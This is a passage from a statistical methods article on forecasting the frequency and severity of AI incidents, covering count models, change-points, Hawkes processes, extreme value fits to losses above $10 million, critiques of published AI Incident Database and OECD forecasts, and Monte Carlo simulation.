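With α = 0, this is the Poisson model. With a mean of 20 and α = 0.1, the variance is 60, so the standard deviation is 7.7 instead of the Poisson model's 4.5. The forecast barely changes, but its interval gets wider.

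The analyst has to remove the trend before checking for extra scatter. The catalogue's ratio of 3.9 comes from its growth, and almost no scatter remains around the fitted curve. But five counts are too few to estimate scatter reliably. If the true variance around the trend were four times the mean, the standard error would double and the interval for the year 6 mean would widen from 18–52 to about 10–90.

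In Abraham and colleagues' self-driving data, the ratio of variance to mean depends heavily on what is counted. In one part of the analysis, they report a variance more than 12 times the mean, which they associate with using report dates. Multiple news reports of the same incident could easily explain most of that, because the 75 incidents produced 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If incidents are independent but all the reports of an incident appear in the same month, the variance of the monthly number of reports is at least 7.5 times its mean. When they counted incidents by the month they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and a negative binomial model fitted barely better than a Poisson one.

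The negative binomial model assumes that a high count in one month doesn't help predict the count in the next. If high counts come in long runs, the rate is probably moving between levels, and the model's intervals for a forecast over several months will be too narrow.

### Change-points and hidden regimes

A rate can also jump. A *change-point* model has one constant rate before a date and another after it:

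> μₜ = λ₁ up to year τ, and λ₂ afterwards

The single jump in the rate that best fits the catalogue comes after year 3, from 6.3 losses a year to 17. This model forecasts 17 losses for year 6, while the trend forecasts 30. The recorded counts are only 4.6 times as probable under the fitted trend as under the fitted jump. A single piece of outside evidence, such as the release in year 4 of a type of agent that businesses adopted immediately, could easily outweigh that difference.

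In one case, the cause of a break in the trend is fairly clear. Cebrian and colleagues studied more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a chatbot's safeguards, from December 2022 to December 2023. The number was rising until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 to make such prompts harder to use, and then it fell. A trend fitted in May would not have predicted the fall.

When nobody knows the date of a break, an algorithm can search for it. More breaks always improve the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one, and the number it finds depends on the size of the penalty. Abraham and colleagues ran the same algorithm with the same penalty on self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and on the collisions that companies reported to California. It found three breaks in the database and five in the collision reports, and only two of the dates matched.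 They link an August 2023 break in the collision reports to Cruise's suspension, but Cruise didn't stop operating until that October. They had also tuned the penalty so that breaks would line up with known events, which makes any match between a break and an event weaker evidence.

A *hidden Markov model* lets the rate switch among a few levels, called regimes. The analyst sees only the counts and infers which regime produced them. Suppose a quiet regime averages 1 incident a month, a busy one averages 5, and each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next month. If this month is busy, the forecast for next month is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The forecast for a month several years away is close to the long-run average of 3.

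This model assumes that future regimes will repeat past ones, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps acquiring new uses. It also needs data from several separate periods in each regime. Abraham and colleagues used six regimes for self-driving cars to match their six phases, but the monthly counts took only five different values, and 57% of the counts were zero. They accept that these data are too sparse for the model.

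### Events that trigger other events

All the models so far treat events as independent once the rate is known. In a *Hawkes process*, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. For example, one criminal's successful deepfake fraud might teach others the method. The rate at time t is

> λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over every earlier event tᵢ

where λ₀ is the background rate and φ gives the increase that an event causes after a given delay. The total area under φ is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers. Those events trigger others, so one background event leads to a cluster with an average size of

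> 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

With n = 0.5, the average cluster has two events, so the long-run rate is twice the background rate. If n is 1 or more, the average cluster size is infinite and the process has no stable long-run rate.

Clustering makes the yearly totals vary more. Call the size of a cluster S, its mean m = 1/(1 − n) and its variance V. The first event directly triggers a Poisson number of others, with mean n, and each of those starts its own cluster of the same kind. The variance of a Poisson number of independent clusters is their expected number times the average of S², so

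> V = n × (V + m²), which gives V = n/(1 − n)³

Background events are themselves a Poisson process. Over a period much longer than the delays between events, the same rule gives

> variance / mean = (average of S²) / (average of S) = (V + m²)/m = 1/(1 − n)²

At n = 0.5 the ratio is 4, so a forecast's standard deviation from chance alone is twice what a Poisson model gives. At n = 0.8 the ratio is 25, and the standard deviation is five times the Poisson value.

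The catalogue's raw ratio of 3.9 is almost exactly what n = 0.5 would produce, so an analyst who overlooked the trend could conclude that other losses had triggered half of the 53. Five yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish a trend from triggering. An analyst would need exact dates to see whether losses bunch together in the days or weeks after an earlier one.

Even exact dates can mislead, because incidents with a shared cause also cluster in time. If a faulty model update hits 50 companies in a week, the first company's loss didn't cause the other 49, and preventing it would not have prevented them. Reporting can also be self-exciting. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to look through local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May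 and July 2026 concern Kosovo. A Hawkes model fitted to the dates when entries were added would show strong self-excitation that came from an editor's research rather than from the incidents themselves.

Abraham and colleagues tried fitting Hawkes processes to their self-driving and deepfake data but gave up because the data were too sparse for reliable estimates. For most kinds of severe AI incident, the analyst will therefore have to assume a value for n, but can at least check how much the forecast changes between, say, n = 0 and n = 0.5.

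### How many years to use

Analysts who don't trust any of these models sometimes average only the most recent years. A shorter window is less out of date but contains fewer events. The last column of this table compares each average with the 30.4 losses that the log-linear trend gives for year 6.

| Years used | Events | Average per year | Relative standard error | Shortfall in year 6 if the trend continues |
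|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 only | 20 | 20.0 | 22% | 34% |
| Years 4–5 | 34 | 17.0 | 17% | 44% |
| Years 3–5 | 43 | 14.3 | 15% | 53% |
| Years 1–5 | 53 | 10.6 | 14% | 65% |

Using all five years instead of year 5 alone reduces the relative standard error from 22% to 14% but nearly doubles the shortfall. The early years add little precision because they contain so few events. With growth this fast, year 5 alone gives a clearly better estimate. The full record would be better if the rate were not growing, and with these numbers of events, the two estimates have about the same typical error when growth is 7% or 8% a year.

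If the trend continues, the log-linear model can use all five years without the shortfall. Its relative standard error for the year 6 mean is 28%, larger than for any window in the table, because it estimates the growth as well as the level. As a compromise, an analyst can fit a trend that gives recent years more weight, but five counts are too few to choose the weights well.

### Two published forecasts

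One published forecast of entries in the AI Incident Database fits a Poisson regression to yearly totals, with a change in the trend at 2021 and extra weight on recent years. A further adjustment prevents the forecast from dipping in its first year. Monte Carlo simulations then include error in the fitted totals and negative binomial variation in growth. The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year, and the 90% interval for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

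They describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030. Those multiples start from 215 incidents, which they label as the 2025 total but their table lists as the total for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, and relative to that count the same interval is a 3.5- to 7-fold increase.

They backtested the model by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only the years before it:

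| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% |

The model's forecasts missed by an average of 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes from 2024, when the baseline forecast only 160 incidents.

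The backtest is also easier than a real forecast. The forecasters added the break at 2021 because they had seen incidents rise sharply from about then, which someone forecasting 2022 could hardly have known. They adjusted the width of the 90% intervals until all three years fell inside, so the perfect coverage is not independent evidence that the intervals are right. Even intervals with a true coverage of only 70% would contain all three results about a third of the time, if the results were independent.

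The 362 incidents recorded for 2025 are 20% more than the median forecast of 302, so the model's forecast was too low again. The forecast and the count may not be fully comparable, because the forecasters' data had 215 incidents for 2024 and the AI Index has 233. Raising the 2025 forecast in the same proportion gives 327, which is still below 362. The count of 362 could also change, since the database keeps updating its figures for past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

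It is too early to judge the median of 438 for 2026. The database added 466 incidents in the year to July 2026, from number 1153, the first in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October, to number 1618. But this total counts incidents by when editors added them, not when they happened. Of the 148 that Atherton lists for the last three months of that period, at least 47 happened before 2026.

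Cebrian and colleagues made the other forecast from the OECD's monitor, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly number of incidents and hazards had grown from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The researchers used exponential smoothing, which updates an estimate with each new month and gives older months steadily less weight. Their worst case exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030, their average case reaches about 1,000, and in their best case strong regulation brings the number below current levels. These scenarios assume different regulation and have no probabilities attached, and the range they cover is so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong.

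Later counts from the OECD's monitor don't match the series that Cebrian and colleagues used. AI News gives a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, both far below the 844 in that series two years earlier. Cebrian and colleagues included hazards, which may explain part of the difference, and the OECD may have changed how it processes articles. However, the OECD's site showed a total of about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, and its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,011 eight weeks later. That is an increase of roughly 1,000 a month, although some of the additions may be older events.

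Depending on the series, the monitor's count is either about a third of the average-case level for 2030 or has already reached it. If 1,000 a month is right, growth of 30% a year would bring the count to the worst case by mid-2030. I wouldn't treat either comparison as a test of the forecast until someone recalculates the whole series with one method.

### Growth that levels off

Exponential growth in incidents can't continue forever, and the forecasters who used the AI Incident Database acknowledge that the rate would probably level off once AI reached full adoption. A common curve for this is the logistic:

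> μₜ = K / (1 + exp(−r × (t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of it, and r is the initial growth rate. At any moment, the growth rate is r × (1 − μₜ/K). It stays close to r, and the curve is almost exponential, until the count becomes a substantial fraction of K and growth slows noticeably.

Here are the catalogue's counts with the exponential fit and a logistic curve whose ceiling is 60 losses a year:

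| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 | | | |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 30 | 68 | 152 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 19.8 | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The exponential and logistic curves both stay within 0.5 of every recorded count. Their forecasts for year 6 differ by less than four losses, while chance alone would typically move the count by five or more. By year 10, the exponential forecast is three times the logistic one. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 600 would also fit the five counts well, and it forecasts about 130 losses in year 10.

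The analyst would probably have to wait until year 7 or 8 to tell the exponential curve from the one with a ceiling of 60. Before then, evidence of a ceiling has to come from outside the catalogue, for example from data on how many of the businesses that could lose $10 million to an AI failure already use AI for work where a failure could be that costly.

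## Fitting the severity of the worst incidents

The other factor of the tail frequency is the exceedance probability, here the chance that a catalogue loss above $10 million also exceeds $1 billion. None of the 53 losses exceeded $1 billion, so the analyst has to fit a curve to the observed losses and extend it beyond that threshold. The usual curve comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

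### Two limit theorems

The older theorem is about maxima. Take n independent draws from one distribution and call the largest Mₙ. It tends to grow with n, so subtract a constant bₙ and divide by a constant aₙ to keep it in a steady range. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the rescaled maximum converges to any distribution other than a single fixed value, the limit must have the form

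> P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

apart from a further shift or change of scale. The number ξ is the *tail shape*. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−z)).

Suitable constants exist for most textbook distributions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. For example, none exist if the probability of exceeding a given loss only halves each time the number of zeros in that loss doubles, say from $1 million to $1 trillion.

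The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes excesses, the amounts by which draws exceed a threshold u. As u rises towards the largest possible value, or towards infinity if there isn't one, the distribution of the excess divided by a suitable scale converges to a *generalized Pareto distribution*. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) point out in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* that this happens under exactly the same condition as the first theorem, and with the same ξ. The second theorem is more useful for a short record because yearly maxima would reduce the catalogue to five numbers, while excesses over $10 million use all 53 entries.

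Both theorems describe a limit, and neither shows how close a $10 million threshold is to it. For draws from a normal distribution, the limit has ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that convergence is so slow that ξ is negative for all practical purposes. The theorems also guarantee only that the absolute gap between the true and fitted probabilities shrinks to zero. A gap of 0.005 hardly matters when the probability is 0.5, but it is half of a probability of 0.01. A curve can therefore match the recorded losses very well and still give a probability of losses above $1 billion that is wrong several-fold.

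The draws must also come from one unchanging distribution, though they can be somewhat dependent if the process is stationary. If next year's largest losses come from a kind of AI system that didn't exist in the period the record covers, neither theorem connects them to the recorded losses.

### What the tail shape means

For losses above a threshold u, the generalized Pareto formula is

> P(X above x, given above u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

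The scale σ is in dollars and sets the size of a typical excess. The tail shape ξ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses get larger. Suppose the fit to the catalogue gives σ = $20 million and ξ = 0.8. Then, in millions of dollars,

> 1 + 0.8 × (1,000 − 10)/20 = 40.6
>
> exceedance probability at $1 billion = 40.6^(−1/0.8) ≈ 0.0098

About 1 in 100 losses above $10 million would exceed $1 billion, which is consistent with seeing none in 53.

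The answer depends heavily on ξ. This table keeps u at $10 million and σ at $20 million:

| ξ | Largest possible loss | Mean loss | Exceedance probability at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $110 million | $27 million | 0 |
| 0 | none | $30 million | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.5 | none | $50 million | 0.0015 |
| 0.8 | none | $110 million | 0.0098 |
| 1 | none | infinite | 0.020 |

When ξ is below 0, losses have a maximum of u − σ/ξ. When ξ is 0, the curve is exponential and losses have no maximum, but very large ones are almost impossible. When ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy. For large losses, each tenfold increase in size then divides the probability of a loss at least that large by about 10^(1/ξ), which is 100 at ξ = 0.5 and 18 at ξ = 0.8. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or higher.

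When ξ is below 1, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. Each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never settles, because eventually a loss arrives that is large enough to pull it up again. An insurer could not set a premium for unlimited cover against such losses, but it could for a policy with a fixed limit.

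Averages are misleading even at ξ = 0.8. For losses over $10 million, the fitted mean excess above that threshold is $100 million, and about half of it comes from the 1% of those losses that exceed $1 billion. A catalogue with no loss that large would typically have an average excess of about $51 million. Insurance priced from that average would cost about half of what the fitted curve implies.

### Choosing the threshold

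A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, but a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases the fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and conclude that none is entirely satisfactory. There is usually no correct threshold, because the pattern changes gradually between ordinary losses and the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 losses above the threshold.

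If excesses over a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, then excesses over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) describes this stability as the basis for extrapolating beyond the record. It also gives analysts two plots for checking a threshold.

The *mean-excess plot* shows the average excess over v for a range of thresholds v. Under the model, this is

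> mean excess over v = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

which is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight. For the catalogue the slope should be 4, so the mean excess rises from $100 million at a threshold of $10 million to $220 million at $40 million. But the plot inherits the problem with averages, since a catalogue with no billion-dollar losses will usually give points well below this line. At ξ of 1 or more there is no line at all.

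The *parameter-stability plot* shows the estimate of ξ and its interval from a separate fit at each threshold. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the estimates stay roughly constant. Neighbouring estimates agree partly because every fit reuses the largest losses. Belzile and Davison add that stable estimates don't show that the model fits, so the analyst should also compare the fitted curve with the largest losses. Some plots are hard to read. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) uses 154 measurements from the River Nidd in England, which have become the standard difficult case because the estimates of ξ behave oddly as the threshold rises.

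Choosing the threshold involves judgement. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to deaths in Finnish and Swedish catastrophes. The mean-excess plot alone suggested a threshold of 30 deaths, but the paper uses 20, based on both the plot and the parameter estimates.

Sometimes the choice matters little. Belzile and Davison applied 14 methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The thresholds ranged from 14 mm, which leaves 663 days, to 53 mm, which leaves 34. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but every estimate of the 100-year rainfall was between 108 and 125 mm. But the record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year event is within the range of the data. A $1 billion loss is beyond the range of the example catalogue, so a similar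 spread in ξ would change the estimate much more.

The catalogue starts at $10 million, so the analyst can raise the threshold but not lower it. The fitted curve predicts that about 35 of the 53 losses exceed $20 million, 20 exceed $40 million and 8 exceed $100 million. Any threshold above about $40 million would leave too few losses to fit.

### Fitting the curve

For n losses x₁, …, xₙ above the threshold, maximum likelihood chooses the σ and ξ that maximise

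> −n log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ log(1 + ξ(xᵢ − u)/σ)

Drees and colleagues show that at the maximum of the likelihood, the average of log(1 + ξ(xᵢ − u)/σ) over the recorded losses equals ξ. The logarithm limits the effect of any one loss. If the catalogue mistakenly listed a $1 billion loss as $10 billion, the average excess would rise by $170 million, but the average of the logarithms by only about 0.04.

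With many losses, the standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√n. For the catalogue it is 1.8/√53 ≈ 0.25, which gives a 95% interval of 0.32 to 1.28. The interval includes 1, so we can't tell from the record whether the mean loss is finite. If the true ξ were 0.8, the interval would typically exclude 1 only with about 310 or more losses above the threshold. Even this standard error may understate the uncertainty. Belzile and Davison warn that maximum likelihood can be badly biased in small samples, and in their simulations it performed worse when ξ was 0.5 or more.

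A popular alternative is *Hill's estimator*, the average of log(xᵢ/u). Its standard error is only ξ/√n, but it assumes that losses above the threshold follow a pure power law, which would require the catalogue's σ to be $8 million instead of $20 million. Applied to losses that follow the catalogue's curve, it would give a ξ of about 1.28 with a standard error of just 0.18, which doesn't reflect the error caused by that assumption. The resulting exceedance probability at $1 billion would be 0.027, nearly three times the correct value.

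### How uncertain the exceedance probability is

With σ held at $20 million, moving ξ across its interval changes the exceedance probability enormously:

| ξ | Exceedance probability at $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.00015 |
| 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 1.28 | 0.039 |

The top of this range is about 260 times the bottom. That calculation holds σ fixed, but σ is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 26%. The formulas in Drees and colleagues give a correlation of −0.53 between the estimates of σ and ξ. A larger σ and a smaller ξ can produce much the same losses over the range the record covers, so when one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low.

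*Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso* (2026) replaces the scale σ with σ(1 + ξ), whose estimate is uncorrelated with that of the shape ξ. For the catalogue, σ(1 + ξ) equals 36. Keeping it at 36 makes σ about 27 when ξ is 0.32 and about 16 when ξ is 1.28. The exceedance probability then ranges from 0.0004 to 0.032, with the highest value about 90 times the lowest.

A *profile-likelihood interval* accounts for uncertainty in both σ and ξ. For each candidate value of the exceedance probability, the analyst finds the best-fitting σ and ξ that produce it. The interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the 53 losses are spread as the fitted curve predicts, the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.043.

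The lower end rises because the likelihood is lopsided. Values of ξ well below 0.8 fit the losses worse than values equally far above it, and the profile-likelihood interval for ξ itself is roughly 0.41 to 1.41 instead of 0.32 to 1.28. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* found that profile-likelihood intervals for ξ were very similar to those from the bootstrap, which refits the model to many simulated data sets.

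So the best estimate is that 1 in 100 losses above $10 million would exceed $1 billion, but the record is compatible with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 23. This interval reflects only uncertainty in the parameters, assuming the tail is generalized Pareto up to $1 billion. Worst-case bounds that drop this assumption are wider.

### Harms that have a maximum

No incident can kill more people than are alive or destroy more than the world's wealth, so severity has a maximum and its ξ can't be positive in the limit. If losses followed the catalogue's curve up to $100 trillion and could go no higher, the theorem's ξ would be −1, because that value describes only losses very close to the maximum. Losses far below the maximum would still fit ξ = 0.8. The analyst wants the value that fits losses around $1 billion, and Belzile and Davison similarly advise against concentrating on the limiting value.

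Whether the maximum matters depends on the quantity of interest. It has almost no effect on the exceedance probability at $1 billion. It can dominate the mean. The following table counts any loss beyond the maximum as equal to it, again with σ at $20 million:

| ξ | Mean excess if the maximum is $1 trillion | Mean excess if the maximum is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $93 million | $98 million |
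| 1.28 | $730 million | $2.1 billion |

Raising the maximum loss a hundredfold adds about 5% to the mean excess at ξ = 0.8 but almost triples it at ξ = 1.28. At ξ = 1.28, setting a maximum makes the mean finite, but its value then depends mostly on the maximum the analyst chooses, and 53 losses between $10 million and $1 billion give no information about where that maximum should be.

### Severity grades instead of dollars

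To fit any of these curves, an analyst needs severities as amounts, but most AI incident records have grades at best. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings leave out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

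MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a closely related scale when it asked experts how likely various AI harms were. It has explicit bounds for financial loss and deaths:

| Level | Financial loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | below $10,000 | none |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | none |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | up to 99 |
| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | up to 1 million |
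| Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | over 1 million |

Each of the middle three levels spans a factor of 100 in dollars, and "severe" spans a factor of about 10,000 in deaths. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catalogue's $10 million threshold and the $1 billion target fall in the middle of adjacent levels, so a count of grades can't show how many losses passed either amount.

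*Interval censoring* is a statistical method for data that give only a range. The likelihood uses the probability that a loss falls between the two bounds instead of the probability of an exact amount. Belzile and Davison recommend it for heavily rounded measurements. It works well when the ranges are narrow, but grades are too coarse. Suppose the analyst knew only that 45 of the catalogue's losses were between $10 million and $100 million and eight were larger. That split supplies only one number, which isn't enough to determine the curve's two parameters. A curve with ξ = 0.3 and σ = $35 million matches the split, and so does one with ξ = 1.2 and σ = $12 million. The probability of exceeding $1 billion is 0.0006 under the first curve and 0.022 under the second.

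Grading errors add to the problem. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that, in an early version of the language-model ratings, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. One point can mean a hundredfold difference in dollars. MIT now reports that the ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But even rare errors can distort the counts in the top grades, because the grades below contain far more incidents. If 1,000 incidents belong in one grade and 20 in the grade above, mistakenly promoting 2% of the 1,000 doubles the count in the higher grade.

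Mylius also doesn't claim that severity levels are equivalent across types of harm. A "severe" privacy breach and a "severe" financial loss can't go into the same curve unless someone decides how to convert one into the other. Fitting dollars and deaths separately is safer, although it leaves fewer incidents for each.

### Few losses with a price

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that histories of settled insurance claims do not yet exist for losses caused by AI agents. Its model of what agents' mistakes cost uses 10,037 cybersecurity incidents to check which kinds of loss it covers, but only 31 public cases to set its dollar amounts. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 of the model's labels without changes. Xu and colleagues say this agreement supports the labels but not the size of the losses, and they do not offer their results as final insurance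 rates. Even if all 31 cases exceeded a single threshold, an estimate of ξ near 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.32.

Some models of AI risk adopt a generalized Pareto tail without estimating it from losses. Perrier, for example, derives one mathematically. In that model, a catastrophe happens when some underlying quantity, such as the resources an AI system controls, crosses a critical level. If the quantity can exceed that level by any amount and the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the losses do too. This may justify the form of the curve, but the derivation gets heavy-tailed losses by assuming that the underlying quantity is heavy-tailed, and it gives no value for ξ.

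*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on a similar system without AI. For an AI-driven warehouse robot, it takes a distribution fitted to conventional robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose severity follows a generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ and revise them as incidents accumulate. This is reasonable when there is no incident data to fit, but the forecast will mostly reflect the experts' choice of ξ. In the catalogue, for example, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the probability of exceeding $1 billion more than sixfold.

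For comparison, *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates ξ at 0.36 for economic losses from climate extremes (2,341 daily observations) and 0.46 for deaths (4,039). Both values imply a finite mean. With ξ = 0.36 and the same σ, the catalogue's exceedance probability at $1 billion would be 0.0003 instead of 0.0098. But nobody has shown that AI losses resemble weather losses. A defect in a widely used model can hit customers everywhere at once, whereas a storm hits one region. This is a reason to expect a heavier tail for AI losses if the analyst counts all the harm from one defect as one incident. Tests can supply far more observations than claims do, and researchers apply extreme value methods to model outputs, but those outputs have no dollar value.

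### Mixtures of unlike incidents

AI incidents have little in common beyond the technology. MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. A severity curve fitted to all these incidents therefore describes a mixture that keeps changing.

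Suppose 48 of the catalogue's 53 losses are frauds, whose excesses over $10 million follow an exponential curve with a mean of $20 million. The other five are failures of AI systems that run infrastructure, whose excesses follow a curve with σ = $100 million and ξ = 0.8. A fraud has practically no chance of exceeding $1 billion, and an infrastructure failure has a 6.5% chance. The chance that a loss from the mixture exceeds $1 billion is therefore 5/53 of 6.5%, or about 0.6%.

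Almost all the information about billion-dollar losses is therefore in five events, but the other 48 largely determine the fitted curve. Raising the threshold to $100 million would remove most of the frauds, since infrastructure failures make up more than four-fifths of the losses expected above that level. But it would leave only about three losses. If infrastructure failures rise to ten of every 53 losses, the exceedance probability doubles, even though neither kind of loss has become more severe.

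The obvious remedy is to fit each kind of incident separately, and each kind then also needs its own rate. But the kinds most likely to cause a catastrophe will usually have the fewest recorded losses.

### Severity that changes over time

The generalized Pareto parameters can vary with time just as the rate can. The simplest models are

> log σₜ = a + b × t, with ξ constant
>
> ξₜ = c + d × t

Maximum likelihood estimates the trend together with the model's other parameters. The threshold can also change over time, for example by following the 80th or 90th percentile of recent losses, but setting it this way requires data on smaller losses.

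*covXtreme* (Towe, Ross and colleagues, 2023) presents software for modelling extreme ocean conditions that lets the scale vary with factors such as season and storm direction. The software penalises abrupt changes in the scale and keeps ξ constant because ξ is harder to estimate. Towe and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions can bias the estimates in exchange for making them less variable, and say that typical samples support only fairly simple models of change.

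The example catalogue is much too small to detect a plausible change in ξ. Years 1 to 3 have 19 losses and years 4 and 5 have 34. If ξ is about 0.8, its estimates for the two periods have standard errors of 0.41 and 0.31, so the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.52. The estimate would have to change by about 1.0, for instance from 0.3 to 1.3, for the change to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A change in σ is easier to detect if ξ stays the same, but σ would still have to grow about 2.5-fold to reach that level.

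An increase in ξ also has little effect on the losses that a short record contains. Here is what the 34 losses of years 4 and 5 would look like under three assumptions:

| σ and ξ in years 4 and 5 | Expected losses above $100 million | Exceedance probability at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million and 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.0098 |
| $20 million and 1.0 | 6.2 | 0.020 |
| $40 million and 0.8 | 9.4 | 0.023 |

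Raising the shape parameter ξ from 0.8 to 1.0 doubles the probability of a billion-dollar loss and makes the mean infinite, but the expected number of losses above $100 million rises by only one. Detecting that change reliably would take about 2,500 losses above the threshold, split evenly between the two periods. A change in reporting could also easily hide the increase in ξ, because the tail will seem lighter if the database starts to include more of the smaller losses.

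In most cases the analyst therefore has to keep ξ constant and repeat the calculation with other values of ξ. If the analyst has a reason to expect heavier tails, such as AI agents gaining control of larger sums of money, they have to assume how much ξ increases.

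## Combining rate and severity by simulation

The example catalogue now has a fitted rate of about 30 losses above $10 million in year 6 and a fitted probability of 0.0098 that such a loss exceeds $1 billion. Together they give a first answer to the question of how likely a billion-dollar loss is next year:

> 30.4 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.30 losses above $1 billion
>
> P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−0.30) ≈ 26%

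This is for recorded losses. If a third of losses of every size are missing from the catalogue, the chance is about 36%.

That calculation doesn't need a computer, but an insurer also wants to know how large the year's total could be, what remains after deductibles and policy limits, and what happens if the losses have a common cause. These questions rarely have simple formulas, so analysts use simulation.

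### The algorithm

For the catalogue, the simulation goes like this:

1. Draw a rate μ, a scale σ and a tail shape ξ from distributions that describe how uncertain each one is.
2. Draw the number of losses in the year from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
3. Draw a severity for each loss from the generalized Pareto distribution with that σ and ξ.
4. Record the largest loss and the total.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times.
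6. Count the share of simulated years in which the largest loss exceeded $1 billion.

*Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) gives almost the same steps for a bank's yearly losses from events such as fraud and system failures. The version in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) leaves out step 1 and treats the fitted numbers as exact.

Step 3 needs only a random number U between 0 and 1:

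> severity = u + (σ/ξ) × (U^(−ξ) − 1)

With the catalogue's threshold u of $10 million, σ = $20 million and ξ = 0.8, a U of 0.5 gives a loss of $29 million, 0.01 gives $980 million and 0.009 gives $1.07 billion. A loss exceeds $1 billion only when U is below about 0.0098, which matches the exceedance probability. One simulated year might have 27 losses, the largest $310 million, and a total of $1.3 billion. The next might have 34, one of them larger than the previous year's total.

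Insurers' catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes use the same scheme. They generate thousands of artificial years, give each a random set of disasters, and calculate the loss each disaster would cause to the buildings the insurer covers. The severities come from physics and engineering instead of a curve fitted to past claims. The insurer then sorts the years by loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-100-year loss is the 100th largest and the 1-in-250-year loss is the 40th largest.

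Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate losses at these two levels for AI catastrophes too, but say that much of the infrastructure this needs doesn't exist yet. The levels for the largest single loss in the catalogue's year 6 are about $15 billion and $32 billion, while the median is about $500 million. Because the catalogue's rate is growing, "1-in-100-year" here means a 1% chance next year.

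### How many runs it takes

Each run scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The average of N independent scores has the same mean, and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing its standard deviation by p gives the relative simulation error:

> relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN))

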